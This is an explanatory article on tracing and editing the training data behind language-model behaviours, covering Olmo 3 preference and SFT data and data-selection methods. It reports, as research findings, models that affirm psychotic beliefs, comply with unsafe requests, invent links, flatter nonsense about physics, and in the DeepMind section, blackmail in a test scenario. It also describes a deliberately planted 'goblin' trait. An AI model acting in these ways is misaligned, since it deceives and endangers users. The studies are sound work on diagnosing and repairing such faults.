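The preference pairs rewarded compliance in one of the two blocks and refusal in the other, so the data also contained examples of the refusals the model failed to learn. *Where do LLM values come from* raises this as a general problem for attribution. It uses Xiao and Aranguri's scores to trace another fault, in which Olmo 3 learned during DPO to affirm users' psychotic beliefs. The highest-scored pair rewarded compliance and the lowest-scored pair rewarded refusal. Every behaviour has a highest-scored pair, so finding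 it does not explain why the pairs that rewarded the opposite behaviour had less effect.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question for a whole dataset before training on it. Most of them work at Goodfire, which calls the approach predictive data debugging. Goodfire is building it into Silico, a product it sells to developers, and the company's post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, also advertises Silico. Some of the post's claims are stronger than the paper's.

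The dataset was Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Its labels come partly from an LLM judge and partly from a rule. The RLHF Book's *From research to practice* describes the rule, which labels a small model's answer as preferred over an even smaller model's. This usually picks the better answer, but it doesn't account for whether either answer should have been a refusal.

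Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's SFT data and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations. They grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters, each standing roughly for a concept, such as religious doctrine or refusal. For each preference pair and each cluster, they then calculated

u = (features active only in the preferred answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster.

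A feature is active in an answer if it responds to more than 1 per cent of the answer's tokens. If four of a cluster's ten features are active only in the preferred answer and one is active only in the rejected answer, u is 0.3.

They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by topic, using the features present in either answer, regardless of which one. Sorting by the difference between the answers would have guaranteed that the groups differed in what they reward. The effect for one group and one cluster is the average u inside the group minus the average u in all other pairs. This subtraction removes patterns that hold across the dataset, such as preferred answers activating more features because they are longer. The researchers kept an effect only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

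To test the predictions, they ran DPO and compared how often the features appeared in the model's answers before and after. The predictions for the whole dataset had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes. A second version of the method estimates what the data rewards for a particular kind of prompt, and its predictions had an R² of only 0.58. Many of these kinds of prompt each make up about 0.1 per cent of the data, so their effect is small and harder to predict.

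The figure of 0.9 is high, but it describes broad changes. The dataset-wide method mostly finds formatting, standard refusal phrases and an assistant's tone, which occur throughout the data. The researchers also took the test prompts from Dolci itself and measured both the predictions and the outcomes with the same features. The result shows that the average difference between preferred and rejected answers predicts well how the model will change on similar prompts, but not how well the method predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations or which pairs caused a given change.

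In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels made a similar prediction with a simpler method. They projected the difference vectors of Dolci pairs onto directions for many values and ranked the values by their average projection. The ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes in the values during DPO. *Where do LLM values come from* extends the work to more models and calls its results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall with the model's tendency to refuse, so a method that predicts only a change in refusals can get much of the ranking right.

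### A planted word

Bhalla and colleagues tested their repairs on faults they had created themselves. In the best-known case, they rewrote about 5 per cent of the SFT answers and created new preference pairs for about 5 per cent of the DPO prompts, so that the preferred answers included the word "goblin", an allusion to a real fault at OpenAI. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to general test questions.

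They tried four repairs during DPO. Token filtering leaves the offending words out of the training signal. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for goblins during training, so that the model learns to produce them only on request, and leaves the instruction out afterwards. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward:

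new reward = old reward − λ × concept score.

All four greatly reduced the goblins. Goodfire presents this as proof that the method can both find and fix a known fault, but the evidence is stronger for fixing than for finding. The researchers built the goblin direction from pairs of answers written with and without goblins, so they already knew what to look for. A single unusual word is also an easy target. Token filtering worked less well on traits such as overconfidence, which are not tied to particular words.

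### Lost refusals in Dolci

The predictions also revealed faults in some groups of pairs, where the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, often ones presented as fiction. After DPO, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement. Sun and colleagues independently found that safety-related values became stronger in Olmo 3 during SFT and weaker during DPO.

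Ai2 (2026), which created the dataset, accepts the finding and writes that Goodfire traced part of the loss to individual pairs. It credits the open release of data, checkpoints and training recipes with making the finding possible. Outsiders could not attempt this analysis on most commercial models because the preference data is secret.

Reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. Filtering the data helped less because, according to Bhalla and colleagues, it can only stop a model from learning something, while reward shaping with a larger λ can push the model further in the opposite direction than the data alone would. Reward shaping changes the training objective and not the data, so the post's description of the outcome as training on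 a "debugged dataset" doesn't fit the repair that worked best.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold type, emojis or tables. Most methods also reduced the other habits, which suggests that the directions they used represented decorated text in general. Filters based on single sparse autoencoder features were more precise but removed less of the targeted habit.

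### Invented links and flattery about physics

The method that looks at particular kinds of prompt revealed faults that few people would think to test for. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the DPO model gave many more links than the SFT model, and manual checks showed that almost all were invented. When users offered profound-sounding nonsense about physics, the DPO model praised them, while the SFT model replied neutrally. General tests of sycophancy would have missed this problem, because DPO changed their scores only slightly. After DPO, the model was also better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and more willing to write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

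Bhalla and colleagues tried their repairs on all four faults and reported the best result for each. Every fault became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented more links than it had before DPO. They attribute the weak results to overlap between concepts. Flattery about physics, for example, combines flattery with physics content that a developer wants to keep. The preference data also contained little other flattery for a repair to act on. Raising λ brought general sycophancy back to about its level before DPO, which was already high, and raising λ further only damaged the model's general ability.

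The fan fiction shows another limit of editing preference data. The researchers searched for typical wording and removed the pairs they found, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They attribute the result to the model having already learned to write the stories during SFT, and to other preference pairs that reinforced this behavior by rewarding related kinds of writing. If they are right, a developer would have to look for the cause in both the SFT data and the preference data.

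## Assistant behaviours that filtering did not remove from OLMo 3

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser, Lee and colleagues tried to do with OLMo 3's SFT data what Xiao and Aranguri had done with OLMo 2's preference data. They chose seven behaviours that the model shows after SFT, scored the training examples for each behaviour, and retrained the model without the highest-scoring examples. Filtering clearly reduced only one of the seven behaviours, refusal.

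### A small copy of the SFT stage

Ai2's SFT dataset for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 has almost 2.3 million examples, too many for a project that has to retrain a model dozens of times. The researchers took a sample of about 25,000 that kept the original mix of subjects and left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens. They used it to train a LoRA adapter on the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training. Mid-training comes between pretraining and SFT, and Olmo 3 learned from another 100 billion tokens during it, chosen to improve its maths, code and reasoning.

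The seven habits were using bold type and other structured formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the views of the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. Most developers want the refusals and may not mind some of the others. The aim was to test whether editing the data could control these habits. Each habit had a test of 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric. For the feelings habit, +5 meant the answer prominently called the user's feelings valid, and −5 meant it dealt only with the facts.

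The researchers also checked how far the small run had turned the model into an assistant.

| Model | Ends its reasoning cleanly before answering | Gives a usable assistant answer |
|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 35.2% | 14.5% |
| After the small SFT run | 97.6% | 49% |
| Ai2's own SFT model | 99.6% | 98% |

In the small run, the model learned the format of a reasoning model, but half of its answers were still unusable. The results are therefore better evidence about the early part of SFT than about the whole stage.

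### Four ways to score the examples

The researchers used EK-FAC as the best influence function they could run with a reasonable amount of compute. It took about two hours on eight H200 processors. For the probe, they had a larger Olmo 3 model write answers that would score +5 and −5 on each rubric. They then trained a classifier to separate the activations of the two sets of answers, and took the probe's direction from that classifier.

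The activation-shift score adapts the one that Goodfire used successfully on preference pairs. An SFT example has no rejected answer to subtract, so the researchers subtracted the activations of the earlier model from those of the later one. If a₀ and a₁ are the average activations before and after the small SFT run, then

v = average of [a₁(q) − a₀(q)] over queries q that bring out the habit,

score(x) = v·[a₁(x) − a₀(x)] / |v|.

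An example scores high if SFT changed the model's activations on it in the same direction as on the queries. But v includes everything SFT changed on those queries, including the general shift towards answering like an assistant, so the directions for different habits may overlap heavily.

Finally, Gemini 3 Flash acted as an LLM judge and rated each example from −5 to 5. Its instructions were to ignore the topic, look for patterns that could strengthen the habit indirectly, such as deferring to the user or avoiding disagreement, and give most ordinary answers a zero. These instructions suit a habit like flattery better than one like using bold type. If fewer than 2,500 examples scored above zero, some of the judge's top 10 per cent would also have been chosen from examples tied at zero. The judge's failures are therefore weaker evidence than they would be with instructions written for each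 habit.

### Removing a tenth or a quarter of the data

For each habit and each method, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the examples, about 2,500, and retrained from the mid-trained model. In a second round they removed 25 per cent. In both rounds they compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random.

When filters removed 10 per cent of the training data, only refusal fell clearly more than it did with random removal. Removing 25 per cent reduced the other behaviours little further, and several filters did worse than random removal. The tests could have missed a small effect, since a share near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 answers, but they would have detected a filter that removed most of a behaviour.

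The feelings habit is the hardest failure to explain. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples pair "valid" with a word like "feeling", and about 300 contain "feeling" at all, so a filter that removes 2,500 examples could have removed all of them. Deleting exactly those 300 would have shown whether the methods missed the obvious examples or the model would have learned the habit without them.

The model trained without the examples that the probe selected for ethical frameworks cited such frameworks less, but only because the training run had failed to produce an assistant. It also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit. Models with low scores on the habits often had low scores for usable answers too. Tests of a filter therefore need to measure general ability as well as the target habit, since a failed training run can also lower the target score.

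The researchers also removed data in increasing amounts, but only for one habit and one method, because each series of removals took over two hours. The habit declined as they removed the examples that the judge had rated highest for presenting both sides, but it declined just as much when they removed examples at random.

Filtering worked better on refusal. The probe and the judge were the best at finding the examples behind it, and the probe cost much less to run. Filtering probably succeeded because the relevant examples are a small set. About 4 per cent of Ai2's full dataset comes from collections meant to teach safe behaviour, which would be roughly 1,000 examples in the sample, so a filter that removes 2,500 can remove nearly all of them. The result also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that safety-related values grow stronger during Olmo 3's SFT.

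These experiments cover only post-training. One reader welcomed the experimental support for what practitioners already believed but found the post's title mildly misleading. The researchers replied that they associate data filtering with post-training, and agreed that their work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data.

### Training on code alone

A filter can fail because it picks the wrong examples. To avoid this, Rosser and colleagues trained one model only on the coding problems in Ai2's dataset and another only on reasoning and science problems. This removed every emotional conversation and political question, which no ranking of the mixed data would have done.

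All the habits except refusal still appeared, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture. If a model trained on programming exercises presents both sides of a political dispute, it cannot have learned to do so from political examples in its SFT data. A better attribution method would therefore probably not have helped remove most of the habits.

To test refusal further, the researchers took the coding model, added the quarter of the original sample that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, and trained again. The refusals returned, and were more frequent than in the model trained without the top 10 per cent. Together with the removal test, this is good evidence that the selected examples teach refusal. Adding a random quarter for comparison would make the evidence stronger, since a random quarter would also contain about 250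 safety examples.

### Risky financial advice as a control

To check whether the four methods were badly built, the researchers ran them on data where they already knew which examples were harmful. They used the same half-and-half mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations on which the probe beat EK-FAC. The advice came from a dataset published by Turner and colleagues in 2025. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes answers in this type of data as suggesting putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. Training on the mixture causes emergent misalignment, but training on the ordinary half alone does not.

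Each method removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples. GPT-4o then judged the retrained model's answers to eight questions, with 100 answers to each.

| What chose the examples to remove | Share of risky examples found | Risky examples left in the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Chance | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
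| Activation shift | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The judge did as well as a perfect filter, and the probe came close. EK-FAC did not clearly beat chance, because the 1.8-point gap between two sets of about 800 answers is roughly one standard error. EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the activation-shift score did, but filtering with it left a model that misbehaved twice as often.

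The methods succeed here because the misbehaviour comes from a single source that looks nothing like the rest of the data, and nothing else would cause it once that source is removed. Telling reckless financial advice from small talk nearly solves the problem. In the Olmo 3 sample, the examples that make a model present both sides are not clearly distinct from the rest.

The control was also easier because it allowed each method to remove half of the data, whereas the main experiment stopped at a quarter. The researchers do not discuss this difference. If the limit had been 10 per cent, even a perfect filter would have left 4,800 risky examples in the mixture, and Paulo and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with only 295 pieces of bad advice. The control shows that most of the rankings were informative, but not that removing 10 per cent of the data would have been enough to change a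 behaviour supported by thousands of examples. This objection is weak for the feelings habit, which has only dozens of obvious examples.

### Teaching a behaviour or bringing it out

Rosser and colleagues offer two explanations. SFT may teach these behaviours through so many examples that no subset contributes much. Alternatively, the model may already have the behaviours after mid-training, as part of one or more assistant characters it has learned to imitate, and SFT may only make it act as the assistant more consistently.

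Training can appear to teach a behaviour when it only brings it out. Suppose a model presents both sides in 80 per cent of its usable assistant answers and never in the others. The mid-trained model gives usable answers 14.5 per cent of the time, so it would present both sides in about 12 per cent of all answers. After the small SFT run, 49 per cent of answers are usable, so the figure would rise to 39 per cent. The habit would seem to have tripled, even though the model still presents both sides in the same share of its usable answers. A filter could then reduce the habit only by making the model a worse assistant, which is what happened with the probe for ethical frameworks.

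The researchers tested this by comparing the two models more fairly. In one version, they began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," because its reasoning often starts that way when it behaves like an assistant. In another, they counted only usable answers. Either change brought the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one, and for some habits the difference disappeared. Differences remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, and adding "Okay" did not increase refusals. These three habits were also weak or absent after training on code.

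The researchers also took answers from Ai2's own SFT model, cut each one off just before the habit appeared, and had both models continue. The mid-trained model also showed most of the habits. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so the researchers conclude that SFT did teach those two. The test somewhat favours the mid-trained model, because a fine-tuned model wrote the start of every answer and may already have set up the habit.

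The model had many chances to learn assistant behaviours during mid-training. Instruction data and reasoning traces made up about 14 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens, and they included SFT data from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project whose data also went into the SFT set for Olmo 3. The small SFT run used a sample of 25,000 examples, which contains at most 0.2 billion tokens. The model had already seen about 70 times as much text of this kind as the run could provide, so removing a tenth of the sample was a minor change. A reader raised the same concern in the comments, and the researchers replied that it was why they had repeated some experiments on the model from before mid-training.

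That earlier model needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and it then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially for validating feelings when the researchers removed 10 per cent. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced the habits less fully than it had in the mid-trained model. Both differences would be expected if mid-training had supplied part of the assistant character. But the habits did not disappear, so either the model learns them from examples spread throughout the SFT data after all, or pretraining had already supplied some of the character. The researchers could not check what this model did before SFT, because it gave a usable assistant answer only 0.6 per cent of the time, with or without "Okay".

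The two explanations can also both be true. One commenter suggested that the text features that bring out the character are scattered through the whole dataset in ways that people can't detect by reading it. The researchers called the idea reasonable and said that confirming their own account would need further work. Any version of their account has difficulty explaining why the model validates feelings, because their tests indicate that SFT taught the habit, yet very few examples display it and filtering the mid-trained model's SFT data did not remove it.

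Developers should test the pre-SFT checkpoint before scoring any SFT data. If that checkpoint already shows the behaviour whenever it does act as an assistant, the examples that cause it are probably not in the SFT set.

### Removing answers or replacing them

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports a similar failure with a different model. The company's interpretability team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, with answers written by a larger Gemini model. The trained model's outputs often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, a trait inherited from the larger model. The trait did not appear when the team trained the base model on Olmo 3's original answers to the same prompts.

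The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on the trait, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with the original Olmo 3 answers removed it. The same thing happened with a model's willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test scenario, this time with 540 prompts that had led to role-play. The team thinks that when a developer deletes the examples of a behaviour, the model still learns it from related behaviour in the remaining examples, whereas replacement answers show the model what to do instead.

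Google DeepMind also explains why attribution works poorly in such cases. Estimating the effect of a small removal is informative when a behaviour depends on a few examples, but not when any large enough part of the data will produce it. Suppose that any 5,000 of the 25,000 examples in the Olmo 3 sample are enough to teach the model all its assistant behaviours. Removing one example then changes nothing, and neither does removing 6,250. The correct attribution score for every example is therefore zero, and only noise determines which examples rank in the top tenth.

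Rosser and colleagues deleted every double asterisk, the mark that produces bold type, from the training data. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall, even though the edited data gave it thousands of plain answers to imitate. If replacement works better than removal, bold type should have been the easiest habit to change. The researchers take this result as further evidence that editing SFT data cannot remove the habit.

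This is their least secure result. A reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help reported that removing the marks did reduce bold type if they were removed from the right data. The reader thought the researchers had cleaned only the coding examples, although the post describes cleaning all of them. In the original figures, bold type rose from 29 per cent of answers before SFT to 96 per cent after it, but the reader found 69 per cent before SFT when the prompts used the standard chat format. The reader warned that the test questions may have differed and that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, and asked for the code. If 69 per cent is closer to the truth, much of the behaviour predates SFT, which added 27 percentage points instead of 67.

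## Examples that support useful abilities

Developers also use attribution scores to look for beneficial examples, which strengthen a wanted behaviour. They can then train on more data of that kind, or edit other examples to strengthen the same behaviour.

### Selecting data for a target task

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) designed *LESS* to find training examples that support useful abilities. It also served as a baseline in several of the experiments on harmful data. From about 270,000 general instruction examples, they tried to pick the 5 per cent that would most improve a model's results on a target test, using a few sample questions from that test.

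The method starts from the effect of one training step. If plain gradient descent takes a step of size η on an example z, the loss on a query q changes by about

−η ∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z),

so the example helps when its gradient points the same way as the query's. Most developers train language models with Adam, an algorithm that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. LESS therefore replaces the example's gradient with Γ(z), the update Adam would make. It also compares only directions, which avoids the bias towards short answers:

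score(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(q), Γ(z)), with both vectors taken at checkpoint i.

The gradients used to select training data depend on the model, which itself depends on the data it was trained on. Xia and colleagues avoid this circularity with a short warm-up run that trains a LoRA adapter for four passes over a random 5 per cent of the data. They save a checkpoint after each pass, compress every gradient to 8,192 numbers and store the results for reuse with other target tasks.

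The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (finding answers in passages in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning problems).

| Test | Random 5% | Word matching, 5% | LESS, 5% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

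With two other models included, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons and beat the full dataset in five. The paper reports a gain over random selection of 2 to 5 points, but the gains in its results range from 0.6 to 3.7. The selected examples also looked sensible. For a Bengali question, word matching picked Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example that also required finding the answer in a passage.

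Later comparisons were less favourable to LESS, though one found that its gradient similarity does predict loss on the query, as it was derived to do. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) sorted a pool of instruction data into ten bands by similarity to the query, then trained a model on 500 examples from each band. Loss on the query rose steadily from the most similar band to the least similar when similarity was measured with LESS's gradients, but followed the ranking poorly when it was measured with hidden states or sentence embeddings.

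Test scores followed the ranking less closely. In the most similar band, sentence embeddings beat LESS on four of five tests, despite a much higher loss on the query. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to the exact sample answers, whereas most tests only check whether the final answer is right. Nayak and colleagues also found that LESS's advantage shrank as the subsets grew towards 10,000 examples, and that random subsets often matched popular selection methods. When they switched to a pool of Olmo 3's instruction data, the methods that need less compute equalled or beat LESS on the tests.

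A good result for a selected set is also weak evidence that the examples within it were ranked correctly. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) replaced the full gradients with gradients of the output layer alone, which don't require working backwards through the network. The two methods ranked individual examples differently, but across 60 combinations of model, test and subset size, the resulting test scores differed by only 1.3 points on average. This is probably because different examples can have a similar combined effect on the parameters, and the combined gradients of the two selections did point in similar directions.

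In Zhang and colleagues' setup, computing the gradients for LESS took at least 97 per cent of the compute for selection and fine-tuning, or more than 30 times as much as the fine-tuning itself. That much compute is hard to justify for a gain of two or three points unless the developer reuses the stored gradients for many tasks.

### Teaching models to decline unanswerable questions

Selection methods like LESS choose training examples without changing them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether influential examples become more useful if a developer changes what they teach. The goal was for the model to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world.

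The query consisted of 300 questions, each paired with a one-sentence reply declining to answer. Most of the questions had no known answer or rested on a false premise. The researchers used EK-FAC to score 64,000 examples from the SFT data for OLMo 2, then selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each group making up 2.5 per cent of those scored. In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In a low-scoring one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compares them anyway.

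The researchers then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the data in the same order and changing only the selected examples. They tried deleting the examples, doubling their weight in the loss, and replacing their answers with either stock refusals or stock statements of willingness to help. They made the same changes to random sets of 1,600 examples.

Deleting the highest- or lowest-scored examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects on how often a model declined, often no larger than with random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. If the scores were right, deleting the highest-scored examples would make the model decline less often and doubling their weight would make it decline more often, with the opposite effects for the lowest-scored examples. Trying other weights or doubling the number of examples didn't produce a clearer pattern.

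Deletion worked better on the bad-advice data, where Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a narrow dataset. Here the largest deletion was 5 per cent of a broad dataset, which may have left plenty of other examples from which the model could learn the same behaviour.

Rewriting the selected answers as refusals had much larger effects. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable test questions that each model declined after this change.

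| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scored rewritten | Lowest-scored rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Each model improved by 10 to 16 points more with the better of the two selected sets than with the random set, so the improvement did not come merely from adding 1,600 refusals. Replacing the answers with statements of willingness to help made the models decline less often, and the effect was again larger for the selected examples. Both effects generally grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200. Examples selected with the smallest model also generally worked better than random ones for training the other three.

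The models also began to decline more questions that they should have answered. Rewriting the lowest-scored examples left OLMo2-7B's overall accuracy at 70 per cent, but the share of its refusals that were correct fell from 77 to 68 per cent. These figures imply that, in every 1,000 test questions, the model correctly declined about 70 more and wrongly declined about 70 more. A developer who wants a model to recognise unanswerable questions gains little if it also refuses that many more answerable ones, though the paper describes this as a minor penalty.

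The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. Rewriting the highest-scored examples raised the model's score on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts from 79 to 88 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for rewriting random examples. But its score on XSTest, which includes safe requests that look unsafe, fell from 52 to 25 per cent. Replacing the answers with statements of willingness to help weakened refusals sharply, though the difference between highest-scored and random examples varied by test. The jailbreak score fell to 33 per cent with the highest-scored examples and 35 per cent with random ones. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the score fell from 84 to 42 per cent with the highest-scored examples but only to 63 per cent with random ones.

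### Choosing the example and choosing the change

These experiments separate the choice of which examples to change from the choice of how to change them. A deletion test combines the two, so it can fail even when the ranking has found good examples to change. In Google DeepMind's experiments, replacing answers removed traits that dropping the prompts did not.

Successful rewriting is not evidence that the influence formula was accurate, however. Let s be an example's attribution score with its original answer, and s′ its score with the new answer. For small changes, the formula predicts that the behaviour will change in proportion to

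(w − 1)s if the example's weight changes from 1 to w, and

s′ − s if the new answer replaces the old one.

Deleting the example sets its weight w to 0 and doubling the weight sets w to 2, so the predicted effects are −s and +s. Both changes test the original score s directly. The predicted effect of rewriting the example also depends on s′, which is computed from the gradient of an answer that did not exist when the researchers ranked the data.

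Suppose a high-scored example has s = 1, a low-scored one has s = −3, and rewriting either answer as a refusal would change its score to 2. The first score would rise by 1 and the second by 5. This could explain why three of the four models improved more when the lowest-scored answers were rewritten. Gemma may have been the exception because its ranking was unusual, with between 12 and 15 per cent of its lowest-scored examples among the other models' highest-scored ones.

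The ranking could also be useful for rewriting even if the individual scores were wrong, as long as it found prompts where the model has to choose between answering and declining. Examples from both ends of the ranking were more closely related to unanswerable questions than the dataset as a whole. On OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, also worked well. Influence functions beat a probe and several other gradient methods on that model, but the researchers did not test an LLM judge, which might have found suitable prompts from their text alone.

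### Web text that supports social reasoning

Unlike an SFT example, pretraining text usually has no answer that a developer can replace, and any one document among more than a billion has a tiny effect. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for kinds of text that support an ability. They call the connection between an ability and the training data that shaped it "capability provenance".

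Researchers studied social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model using SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test of how people feel and behave in everyday situations. They compared SocialIQA with ARC-Challenge, which tests science reasoning, and with the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, which test knowledge. They wanted to separate social reasoning from knowledge of social subjects and from general reasoning.

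The researchers considered the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, since the error in estimating such a small effect can easily be larger than the effect. They therefore used a classification of web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 groups, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, or 5.68 million in total. They scored the documents with a gradient method and averaged the scores within each group. If the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the error 100 times smaller.

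Averaging does not remove errors that a whole group shares. Answer length distorted scores in other experiments, and the groups here differ in length. Industrial documentation averages 5,700 words, while literature in the customer-support format averages 245. Comparing the four tests helps with this problem because all four use the same documents.

The short customer-support texts about literature had the most extreme average score of any group for SocialIQA, 16 standard deviations above the mean, but scored below the mean for the other three tests. These texts contain a lot of dialogue and many uses of "I" and "you". Across all 576 groups, SocialIQA's scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other tests, which correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86.

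The customer-support group within literature is so extreme that it accounts for 44 per cent (16²/576) of the variation in SocialIQA's group scores. Leaving it out would raise the three low correlations to roughly 0.35 or 0.37, so social reasoning would still differ from the other abilities, but less sharply. Literature's average score over its 24 formats was 0.91 standard deviations higher for SocialIQA than for ARC-Challenge, and the customer-support group alone would supply about 0.75 of that. The map is therefore better evidence for one kind of short, conversational text than for literature in general.

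### Unlearning the high-scored documents

Retraining Olmo 3 from scratch without the selected documents would have been far too expensive. Matlin and colleagues used unlearning instead, which trains the finished model further so that it predicts chosen documents badly. If g₁ is the gradient of the loss on documents to keep and g₂ the gradient on documents to forget, each step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to

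g₁/|g₁| − g₂/|g₂|.

This lowers the loss on the first set and raises it on the second. The process normally stops when the model's loss on the forgotten documents reaches the original model's loss on shuffled versions of them.

For each of the 24 topics and each test, the researchers made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest scores. They compared the effect with that of forgetting random documents from the same topic, and repeated each comparison with three random seeds. This controls for topic, because if all literature documents supported an ability equally well, forgetting random ones should cause as much damage as forgetting the highest-scoring ones. The table gives the median difference across topics and seeds, along with the score of the customer-support texts about literature.

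| Test | Score of literature in the customer-support format | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting high-scored documents |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.0 | 1.6 points |
| MMLU social sciences | −7.3 | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.9 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU STEM | −5.8 | 0.20 points |

The model scored 80.3 per cent on SocialIQA before unlearning, so the extra loss is small but clear, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.3 to 2.2 points. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) also reports that forgetting the most influential literature documents lowered the SocialIQA score more than forgetting random literature did. The effect was weak for MMLU STEM and statistically indistinguishable from zero for MMLU social sciences. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scored documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

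Sources differ on the size of the random control sets. The first version of the paper uses random sets as large as the selected ones, while HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 selected ones. If the random sets were five times larger, the SocialIQA result may be more impressive, but the comparison would be less controlled because the sets would differ in both size and selection method.

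Matlin and colleagues call this partial validation because it clearly supports the scores for only one test, and only for the documents as a group. It doesn't show which individual documents caused the ability, or how. Unlearning also disturbs a finished model, which is different from training one without the documents.

The experiment also tests the map of 576 groups only indirectly, because the researchers chose what the model would forget using document scores they had considered too noisy, and grouped the documents by topic but not by format. The SocialIQA result suggests that the top of the document ranking does contain useful information. In a separate comparison of whole topics, forgetting text about education and jobs did the most damage on average across the four tests, although literature had stood out on the map for social reasoning.

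In the August version of the paper, Matlin and colleagues report that the unlearning result also held for two other open models trained on different data, but that the influential groups changed with the corpus. A developer therefore can't assume that the kinds of text that supported social reasoning in Olmo 3 will also support it in another model.

### What mattered before and what to show next

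A developer could not choose which text to add from past influence alone, even if it were measured correctly, because the value of adding data depends on the current model, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains. Data that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has learned from it, while other data may become useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between past influence and present value central to their argument for using attribution during pretraining.

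The example with four numbers shows why a ranking computed at the start of training can later be wrong. When the model's estimate was 4 and the query was 2, training on a 1 helped by pulling the estimate down. If later training lowered the estimate to 1.5, another 1 would make it worse and a 3 would improve it, but the original ranking would still place the 1 above the 3.

The amount of remaining training also matters. The paper cites experiments in which models trained on filtered web text did better at first, but models trained on unfiltered text overtook them once the filtered text ran out and had to be repeated.

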